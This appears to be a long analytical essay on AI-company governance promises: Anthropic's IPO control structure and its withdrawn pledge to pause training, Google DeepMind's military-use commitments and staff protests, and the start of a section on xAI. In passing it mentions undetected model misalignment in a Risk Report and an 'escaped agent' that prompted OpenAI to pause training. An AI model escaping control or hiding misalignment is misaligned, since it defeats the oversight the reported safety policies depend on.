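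The founders' share protects their judgment whether or not they hold to the founding purpose. It shields them from investors who don't care about that purpose, but if they drift from it, the share shields them equally well from investors who do. Nothing in the share tests whether they have drifted, and Anthropic assumes they haven't when it argues for the share.

The Trust was supposed to be the independent check, but under the filing it has less power than its majority on the board suggests. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management under the filing. They act through the directors they choose.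 Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a month earlier that the employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Employees may care more about the mission than most shareholders do, but they work for the founders and, like OpenAI's staff in 2023, many of them own a lot of stock.

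Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual safeguard of an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, Reuters reported.

The structure looks more like long-term protection for the purpose than a way for the founders to keep control. The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the Trust's has no expiry date. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share is split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes, so investors could decide a question on which the founders are divided. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, which slows any takeover. Founders who only wanted to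 keep control would have had little reason to include these terms, although none of the terms constrains the seven founders if they all stay and agree.

A lawsuit is the remaining check. Going public makes suing easier, because Delaware lets shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation (PBC) sue its directors. Many funds that can't win a vote at Anthropic could therefore still sue. They would probably lose, since Delaware law defers heavily to a PBC's directors. Scholars interviewed by the Associated Press also thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

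The purpose clause would matter most if Anthropic had to choose between slowing down for safety and keeping up with its rivals. Mowshowitz found that, according to the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but won't slow its model development unless the rest of the industry does too.

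## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause training

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, three years before it filed to go public, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, whether or not its competitors did the same. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026.

### What the policy promised

Anthropic wrote the RSP to deal with dangers that did not exist yet, so it used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. Some safeguards protected against misuse and others against theft of the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy with no restrictions. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and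 left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined (Anthropic, 2026).

Under this scheme, Anthropic would have to pause if its models were about to cross a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic was blunter in the policy itself, writing "We commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", a passage Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

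The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception so that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent ones, since it would be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

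Because the RSP was voluntary, Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough, and it could rewrite the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the procedure for changing the policy, which was much the same in 2025. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the changes. The trustees can object to an amendment but cannot veto it, and weakening the policy is no harder under this procedure than strengthening it.

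Anthropic's staff nevertheless treated the RSP as proof that the company was serious. When a critic complained that the policy did not say when Anthropic would actually pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses among the Sirens.

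### The promise to define the next level

An earlier, smaller dispute was about how far ahead Anthropic would write its rules. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This was a sensible precaution, because a company that writes a rule before needing it cannot fit the rule to a model it already wants to sell.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. A freelance journalist argued the same day that Anthropic had not published a definition of ASL-4 and had abandoned its promise with little public notice. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. Citing the amendment procedure, the spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy whenever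 it liked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist accepted this but answered that the original promise had also covered the tests that would warn of a model approaching those thresholds.

Anthropic's records mostly support the journalist. The changelog at the end of the policy shows that Anthropic removed the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the promise would add "unnecessary complexity", because capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But on its web page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the same revision as "minor updates" and doesn't mention the dropped promise, so it disclosed the change only to people who read the changelog.

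About a week before the release, the company also removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's restrictions, which a few thieves inside the company would hardly affect. That is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic hadn't been about to apply the standard for the first time.

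There is also evidence of good faith. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others, lapses no outsider would have discovered. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

The revision of February 2026 was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new versions shows the main differences.

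| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general commitment to pause |
| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels ahead | Specified for the next capability level only |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed; only a more advanced one remains |
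| Safeguards already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Still required |

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For AI that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers could not steal a model or reliably break its restrictions. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

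Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. These are the situations in which a delay would do Anthropic the least harm. Neither commitment covers the case that the 2023 promise seemed to cover, in which Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready and a careless rival is close behind.

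Williams and Freund describe the withdrawal as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could lower if competitors didn't match it. It now starts with a lower standard that it will raise if competitors match the higher one or if it has a clear lead.

In exchange, Anthropic introduced two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended) and related work, which Anthropic will grade in public but does not treat as "hard commitments". Anthropic has met some of these goals. One was for its own method of finding ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months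 early. This suggests that goals without penalties can still prompt work, though no goal of this kind obliges the company to hold back a model.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. The company must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice, but judged that catastrophic harm from such a flaw was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic might have been less frank if it had been required to claim its risks were acceptable before it could continue.

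The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. But if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gave the trustees a veto over reports that rely heavily on the argument that had replaced the promise to pause training. They had only a right to be consulted when Anthropic withdrew that promise.

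### The versions that followed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the promise. In April it added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It accurately described this as a clarification, since a company doesn't need a policy to be allowed to pause. Later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

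In July Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. The threshold would now be crossed only if overall progress accelerated, not merely if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic also stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all regular staff and guaranteed them to at least 200 employees instead.

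### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. First, it had expected capability thresholds to be clear, but its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove they were dangerous. Slower studies did not settle the matter either, because more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, no company could meet the highest standards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

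These reasons rested on the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious developer loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and is married to Anthropic's president, argued more generally that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely and will come to regret some of them. The old policy also gave everyone at Anthropic an incentive to convince themselves that a model hadn't crossed a threshold when admitting that it had would trigger a pause.

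Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published a notice saying it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. It wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it liked. The rewrite removed the entry-level researcher threshold, along with others. The notice supports Karnofsky's point about incentives, and it also shows how close Anthropic was to crossing a threshold that would have required more of it.

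### Whether people relied on the promise

Many of the critics thought Anthropic was right to change the policy. Habryka called the old RSP "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. They objected that people had relied on these promises and that Anthropic should face consequences for breaking them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that commitments exist so that people can rely on them when circumstances are unfavourable. He said this one had helped Anthropic and its staff dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to regulate.

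Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the rewrite, conceded much of this. He wrote that the company's early text and its employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and said he was partly responsible. He accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, but thought that Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn commitments like its own into law.

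California and New York have adopted part of the idea by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic does not claim that these laws also require developers to pause. Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion that a tougher law was possible in 2023 is hard to test.

Critics have stronger evidence in the dispute over the RSP than they had over Claude 3, when they relied mostly on private conversations. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it always reserved the right to amend the policy, and Karnofsky had long regarded it as less binding than many of his colleagues did. But Anthropic itself writes in version 3.4 that the earlier RSP committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This essentially matches Habryka's account in a comment on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that employees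 had never described the commitment to him as depending on other companies, only as something they might revise as they learned more.

Anthropic also did not use the promise's exception for careless rivals. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one careful developer pauses while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The exception therefore probably would not have applied, so Anthropic changed the rule. It was entitled to do this, and it followed its procedure, published the result and gave reasons, which is more than OpenAI did when it dropped "safely" from its tax return. But readers of a "public commitment" could reasonably have expected revisions to improve it, and this one removed its central obligation.

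### Whether Anthropic withdrew it because of the cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote that AI companies renege on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". He could recall only one exception. His claim is partly right about Anthropic. The company developed and activated its ASL-3 safeguards at what it called reasonable cost, but it withdrew its promise to pause training before it had to put the next safeguards in place, which it expected to be far more expensive and perhaps impossible.

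Anthropic does not seem to have dropped the promise to save its Pentagon contract, even though the defence secretary gave the company his ultimatum on the day it rewrote the RSP. Thomas said that many employees had been able to read drafts of something very similar for at least three months, and that discussions of such a policy went back to January 2025. Some staff were therefore discussing a replacement for about a year while Anthropic still described the RSP as a public commitment. Those discussions were not a decision, and Mowshowitz reported that the board had approved the changes only "very recently", but the company could have told the public sooner that it was reconsidering.

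### What the GovAI analysis concluded

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use its exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return, which they thought was best.

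Anthropic could also have kept a narrower promise to pause, limited to safeguards it knew it could build. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments it could have made without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. Anthropic's difficulty with the highest security levels doesn't explain why it made so few firm commitments.

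They thought the main loss was the signal a pause would have sent. If a leading company had stopped work because its own policy required it, governments and competitors would have had to take notice. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then releasing the model would draw much less attention. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR had a similar worry about "frog-boiling", where danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others because they had never thought a pause likely. Their doubt is a reason to think the promise was worth less than it seemed, though it doesn't help people who believed the promise.

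They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on the RSP. Anthropic's reversal makes it harder to cite any such pledge as a guarantee, but it is less clear that it made competitors behave worse. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that September, although it was responding to an escaped agent, not following Anthropic's example.

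Anthropic has done more about the critics' argument that, if the problem was collective action, it ought to campaign harder for regulation. In June it called for a pause that several leading labs would agree to and others could verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, while repeating that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to another. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft of the company's first bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, the chief executive proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

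### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, which is that AI doubles the pace of progress. If a year's work normally makes AI development nine times more effective, through more computing power and better methods, a year at double speed would make it 81 times more effective. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that the company based its claim on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold.

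Anthropic had written the RSP for this kind of moment. Under the old policy, a model that reached the equivalent threshold would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to stop if they weren't ready. Under the new policy, Anthropic must pursue its roadmap goals, and it must get an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report on such a model. Its promise to delay when it is ahead probably doesn't apply, since Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

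Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic needed the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

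The delay is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without a binding rule. It also fits poorly with Kaplan's claim that stopping alone helps nobody. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but six weeks may be too short to meet that condition. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

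The larger difference from 2023 is who decides when the delay ends. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards met a standard it had published beforehand. Now it can resume when its executives are satisfied. The same is true of a new 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. He wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

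## Google DeepMind and the pledge against weapons

When Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise about how its technology would be used. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who went on to run DeepMind inside Google, has said that under the agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Neither side has published the promise, whereas Anthropic published both its promise to pause training and the withdrawal of that promise.

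Google now supplies its AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over that deal, and other employees who opposed it have relied mostly on public promises from 2018. The main one was a set of principles that Google wrote for itself and could change without asking DeepMind's founders.

### The terms of the 2014 sale

Google paid about $400 million for DeepMind and agreed to create an ethics review board to oversee the technology's safety, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* The founders had made the board a condition of the sale. Futurism reported that the safeguards could keep human-level AI in the hands of Hassabis and his team if they ever built it.

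Outsiders know about the bar on military use mainly through Hassabis. When Perrigo (2025) presented it to him as fact in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he didn't dispute it. But the public doesn't know how long the bar was meant to last, whether Google could end it, or what the founders could do about a breach.

As Hassabis described it, the term was broad enough to stop an army from using DeepMind's software to schedule lorry repairs as well as to aim missiles. It was also hard to enforce. A contract normally gives rights only to the people who signed it, and they can agree to drop a term without telling anyone. The founders who could have objected now worked for the company they would have had to sue. An engineer who joined DeepMind in 2020 because of the promise probably had no claim.

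### The failed bid for a separate structure

DeepMind's leaders later sought more secure independence from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that they proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's work would go to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

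A separate structure might have given DeepMind directors who could refuse a contract that Google wanted. OpenAI's board had similar power in 2023 and struggled to use it, but DeepMind's leaders never secured such a board. By 2021 they could at most threaten to leave, whereas in 2014 they could have refused to sell.

Hassabis came to think that formal safeguards mattered less than he had believed. He told his biographer that he had first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that didn't depend on anyone's good faith, and had then put his energy "into creating real trust". He wanted a say when safety questions came up. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis's view that governance boards "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

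In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research team, to avoid falling behind competitors, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. The merger made the 2014 wording hard to apply because the combined unit builds Gemini, Google's main family of models. The founders' terms would cover most of Google's advanced AI if Gemini counts as technology "coming out of DeepMind", but they may cover almost nothing that Google sells today if they apply only to what the original start-up built.

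### Project Maven and the list of 2018

Google made its public promise because of pressure from its employees. It had been working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that in April 2018 thousands of employees (more than 4,000, according to Digital Trends) signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI principles.

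Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then listed four kinds of AI application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, along with anything else made or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance that breaks international norms;
- technologies with a purpose that goes against accepted principles of human rights and international law.

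Google wrote that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The founders' terms, as Hassabis described them, would have barred DeepMind's technology from all of this work.

Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions, but it also said it had "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Pichai didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to them. But Turner credits the principles for Google's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

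The list also left a gap that became important later. A general-purpose chatbot isn't a weapon, and its principal purpose isn't to injure anyone, even if an army uses it to choose targets. On the same day, Greene (2018), the head of Google's cloud business, went further in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, writing that Google "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems" and would therefore not pursue certain government contracts. Her wording fits a general-purpose model much better because it concerns what customers do with the AI.

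DeepMind's founders also signed a public pledge that year about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The pledge was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using such weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, signed too.

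| Promise | Who made it | What it ruled out | Public text? | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of sale, 2014 | Google, to DeepMind's founders | Military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | No | Probably only the parties |
| Google's AI principles, June 2018 | Google | Weapons, some surveillance and other harmful uses | Yes | Nobody outside Google |
| Pledge on autonomous weapons, 2018 | DeepMind, its founders, Dean and others | Taking part in or supporting lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Nobody |

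### The removal of the list

Employees were already citing these texts against Google's military contracts before Google changed its principles. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter arguing that military work went against the AI principles, *TIME* reported that August. They asked the company to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology and to create a body to keep them from regaining it.

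On 4 February 2025, Google announced new principles in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. The new principles no longer included the list of applications the company would not pursue, and with it the bans on weapons and surveillance.

Hassabis gave two main reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that large language models had become widely available, making much of the technology a commodity, and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He thought Google had a duty to help where it was uniquely capable, such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

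Neither reason explains the change very well. If armies can get similar models anywhere, they have less need of Google's, and a refusal by Google does democracies little harm. In 2018 Google had expressly allowed itself to work with the military on cybersecurity, and nothing on the list prohibited defending people against biological attacks. The threat to democracies is a better reason for removing the ban on weapons, but Hassabis didn't name any weapon he thought Google should now help to build.

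He also insisted that Google had not changed its position. "Nothing's changed about our principles", he told Perrigo, saying the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 text partly supports this, since Google wrote that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". But that test applied to the first item on the list, technologies likely to cause overall harm, whereas Google ruled out weapons regardless of the benefits.

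Turner objects that "I'll decide when I see it" isn't a principle, because a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. This is a little too strong, since weighing benefits against harms is also a kind of commitment. But a ban on weapons was easier for outsiders to check, because finding a weapon would have shown that Google had broken it. To show that Google had weighed the benefits wrongly, they would need to know what Google knew and how it had reasoned.

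Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 contract for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no, then defended the recent update to Google's principles. He didn't say whether the founders' terms had expired, whether he had agreed to give them up, or whether Google had broken them.

In January 2026 Hassabis told DeepMind staff that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security contracts, according to a Claw Times summary of a Business Insider report based on a recording. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, told them that Google had a "robust process" for checking such contracts against its principles, and that the main question was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks.

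### The campaign against the Pentagon deal

That month the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated. Turner expected Google to give in. He thought a limit to lawful uses would rule out little AI-assisted spying, because surveillance law predated modern AI.

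Turner doubted that ordinary protest would work. OpenAI's employees had forced their board to give in in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave, but he thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit. He thought about ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps Dean alone, who was by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In late February he organised a petition asking Dean to oppose such a deal, and about 250 employees signed it within a day or two.

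In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018, and the brief added to their concern. The Project Maven protest therefore still affected Google's dealings with the Pentagon eight years later, even though Google had abandoned the list that came out of it.

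Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. The body would advise on military contracts, and Google would have to tell its AI staff once a year if it had overruled the advice. Turner gave the cloud business two of the seven seats and capped delays at ten days to make the plan easier for Google to accept. He sent the proposal directly to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment.

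Later that month more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. They wrote that the only way to guarantee Google would not become associated with extreme harms was to "reject any classified workloads", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in the UK, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad", she said.

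News of a classified deal broke on 27 April. Google never announced it internally, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He describes its ethical terms as a nonbinding statement of what the military "should not" do and considers them weaker than OpenAI's. On 1 May the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

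In 2018, more than six times as many employees signed, and they asked Google to give up only one project. By 2026, refusing would have hurt Google much more, because the government had shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company for refusing, and OpenAI had already signed a deal. Employees also no longer had a published rule to hold Google to. Under the 2018 list, they could at least have asked how Google would keep its models out of weapons if it couldn't see what the military did with them.

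This is also a problem for the test that replaced the list. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms when it won't know what the uses are, since the military has no reason to report back after an attack. Google can weigh the general benefits of helping the Pentagon before it signs, but that only assesses the customer, not each use. Some evidence suggests that Google's internal checks still work when it can see the use in advance. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

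### What the signers of the 2018 pledge owed

Turner left DeepMind on 9 June 2026. He argued that Dean, Hassabis and the others who signed the pledge on autonomous weapons had three honest options: explain how staying at Google was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer stood by it and why, or quit.

The obvious defence is that selling a model without a ban on autonomous weapons isn't the same as supporting them. Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", because Google was building the best AI it could for a military that wants such weapons and had given up its power to restrict the AI's use. The strength of this reply depends on what "support" means. A researcher who improves Gemini also helps doctors and schoolchildren, and there is no public evidence that Google's models control an autonomous weapon. But Turner's demand for an explanation is reasonable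 even if the signers have a good one, since people make public pledges so that others will rely on them.

Dean left in August. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, but noted that no public information connected it to the Pentagon deal. The connection looks doubtful, since Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest. At the same time, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind and became Alphabet's chief scientist.

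Other departures had a clearer cause. In June a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Liguori resigned in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

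Turner thinks the deal also discredits Hassabis's idea of having a seat at the table, because Hassabis had one and employees who raised ethical concerns still got no binding terms. Turner concedes that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, and outsiders can't know whether he did. Still, insiders who can never show what their influence achieved are asking for a great deal of trust.

### An unpublished promise and a union ballot

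Turner concluded that Google DeepMind "broke its founding promise". In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the deal a "cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold the company on condition that nothing like it would happen. The deal contradicts that condition as Hassabis has described it, if Gemini counts as DeepMind's technology. But if the condition had a time limit, it may have expired, and if the founders agreed to drop it, they share the responsibility with Google. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the contract.

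Keeping the 2014 promise private protected Google more than the people it was meant to reassure. Hassabis could tell recruits and journalists about the promise, but they could not check it or notice when it stopped applying. Nobody has ever announced the end of the 2014 terms. Google did have to announce the removal of its weapons ban in 2025, because the ban was on its website, and the company faced questions within days.

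DeepMind's employees in Britain are now seeking a contract of their own. Much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing. On 12 November 2026 the unions Unite and the Communication Workers Union asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarised a report in *WIRED*. About 1,000 employees in product-focused roles would qualify, though Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200.

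Winning the vote would not by itself give employees the right to refuse military work. When a British employer has to recognise a union by law, it generally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the union could negotiate over military work only if Google agreed. Google has shown little sign of wanting to. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said management had handed earlier talks to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to employees on both sides. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the vote would take place soon, and that the organisers hoped more than half of the London office would turn out.

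## Promises of openness at xAI and Meta

DeepMind's founders wanted to restrict who could use their technology, whereas Elon Musk at xAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta promised to give theirs away. Both men called this open source, a term that strictly means anyone may use, change and share the software for any purpose. Their companies have instead released open weights, sometimes with conditions attached. Both men have also accused rivals of keeping AI to themselves, even as their own companies sold closed models.

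### xAI's purpose and legal form

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its registered aim was "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. That is the standard wording of Nevada's statute, so it isn't specific to xAI. When Musk introduced the company publicly that July, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Neither text mentions open source.

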